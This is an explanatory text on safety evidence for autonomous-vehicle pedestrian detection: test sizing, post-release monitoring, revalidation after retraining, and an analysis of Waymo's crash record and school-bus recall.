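| Claim that depends on it | Together they miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 |
| Possible defeaters | Parked lorries, a shared power supply, a shared clock |
| Claim fails at | 9.9% |
| Test | Check the radar's output for 200 camera misses from ordinary driving |
| Response if the test fails | Add an independent sensor or restrict the domain |

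The 9.9% limit, which comes from the formula for common-cause failures, determines how large the test has to be. The earlier sample of 100 camera misses was slightly too small, because it gave an upper bound of 10.2%. With 200 camera misses, ten of which the radar also missed, the bound would be about 8%, which is low enough. Collecting 200 takes about 200,000 encounters, so the developer probably has to finish this test after release, with extra protection in the meantime.

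### Monitoring after release

The law requires companies to report certain crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. To assess the system's perception in such a crash, an investigator needs to know when the child first became visible, when the system detected the child and when the car braked.

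Crashes are too rare to reveal a moderate decline in perception. Suppose 1,000 of the braking cars each drive 3,000 hours a year and together meet 30,000 pedestrians. If the miss rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 3,000, the expected number of misses rises from three to ten, but the expected number of serious crashes rises only from 0.3 to 1. Even at the higher rate, the fleet has a 37% chance of having no serious crashes that year.

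The developer should also count near misses, including detections that came after the deadline but caused no harm. Recordings make this possible because a pedestrian who was hard to recognise at 30 m is usually obvious at 10 m. Software can follow the person backwards through the recording and work out when the detector should have reported them. This method misses people the system never detected, so someone also has to label a random sample of recordings.

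A new season, a new city or a scratched lens can change the images the cameras capture. If more encounters happen at night than before, the overall miss rate can rise above the target even though the software has not changed.

The developer can detect such a change by comparing the brightness and colours of new images with those of the test set and by tracking how often the guard raises an alarm. Borg and colleagues found that an autoencoder applied to the whole image showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not distinguish small objects from pedestrians. Unfamiliar images are often harmless, so such an alarm is a reason to label new images and measure the miss rate again.

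### What survives a model update

Suppose the developer retrains the detector and leaves the rest of the car unchanged.

| Evidence | Still valid after retraining? |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and description of the domain | Yes, if the car's use stays the same |
| Measurements of the brakes | Yes |
| Proof that the controller tolerates errors within a perception contract | Yes |
| Tests of how often the detector meets that contract | No, the developer has to repeat them |
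| Labelled test images | Yes, unless the developer used them for retraining |
| Miss rates and conformal margins | No, the developer has to calculate them again |
| Runtime monitor's measured performance | No, because the new network may fail on different images |
| Crash-free miles | Only as indirect evidence, if there is good reason to think the new version is at least as safe |

Developers add recorded failures to the training data. They can then use those recordings to check whether the update fixed the known failures, but they need a fresh test set to estimate the miss rate independently, because the model has now trained on the recordings. Dong and colleagues recommend continuing to estimate the key quantities in a safety case during operation, so that the argument can be updated with new evidence.

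### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has one of the largest driverless fleets and publishes comparisons with human drivers. According to NHTSA, its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were covering about two million a week that autumn. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's claim that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. It adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

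A percentage alone does not show how certain a reduction is. If robotaxis had two crashes of some type over a distance in which human drivers would have had 25, the reduction would be 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 99%. The benefit would be clear, but its size would still be uncertain. A reduction in deaths is even harder to establish because, at the human rate in the RAND calculation, 100 million miles would involve only about one death. Even without any deaths, a fleet that continued at two million miles a week would not reach the 275 million miles in that calculation until about March 2027.

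A good record for the whole vehicle is evidence of safe driving under the conditions of the service, but it doesn't measure perception. Two fleets could have the same crash rate even if one misses far more pedestrians. The first might miss one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, with a tenth of its misses causing serious harm. The second might miss ten times as many but drive so slowly that only a hundredth of its misses do. If the second fleet moves to faster roads and a tenth of its misses cause serious harm, its crash rate will be ten times as high. Waymo's record also combines the work of several kinds of sensors, the planner and remote staff, so it doesn't show how often the cameras miss someone.

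Some failures do not appear in crash records. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses without causing a collision.

### How to show that a fix worked

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo attributes the failure to this decision logic, not vision, and states that the sensors remained fully functional.

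The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. The problem arose from the combination of that feature and the new prediction method, so a team that retested only the new method could easily have missed it.

Waymo installed an update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said the company believed the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". The Austin school district disagreed that the problem was over. In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, it said Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the update.

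A later case had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. An update can therefore remove the original defect without making the cars stop reliably for school buses.

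On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

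Both statements can be true, and neither gives a failure rate. The first known incident came eight weeks before the update was finished, and NHTSA's query came almost a year after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents before the update was finished and 30 afterward, over 36 weeks of school. Most incidents would then have followed the update, but the weekly number would have fallen by two-thirds. The published filing hides the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

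Citations are also an incomplete count. The first incident that Waymo linked to the defect led to no citation, and buses make few stops during the summer holidays. The comparison with human drivers is incomplete as well. Education Week (2026) cites an estimate that drivers break school-bus laws 42 million times a year, but calculating their violation rate also requires knowing how often they met a stopped bus and had to wait.

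A convincing test would begin by replaying the recorded incidents with the old and new software. If the old version passes the bus and the new one waits, the update has probably fixed the known cause. The developer then has to count new encounters on the road. By the 3/n rule, showing at 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. If the developer plans in advance to allow one violation, the test needs about 4,750. If each of the fleet's 2,895 cars met a stopped bus once in ten school days, 3,000 encounters would take just over two school weeks. One violation in 1,000 might still be too many, since the fleet would then commit one or two a week.

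The school-bus encounters must cover the ordinary mix of roads, weather and buses, and include those in which the car asks a remote assistant for help. The developer can't rely on the cars' own logs to find these encounters, because a car that fails to recognise a school bus may not record that it met one. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, so their recordings could provide an independent count of the violations and of the times a Waymo car stopped and waited.
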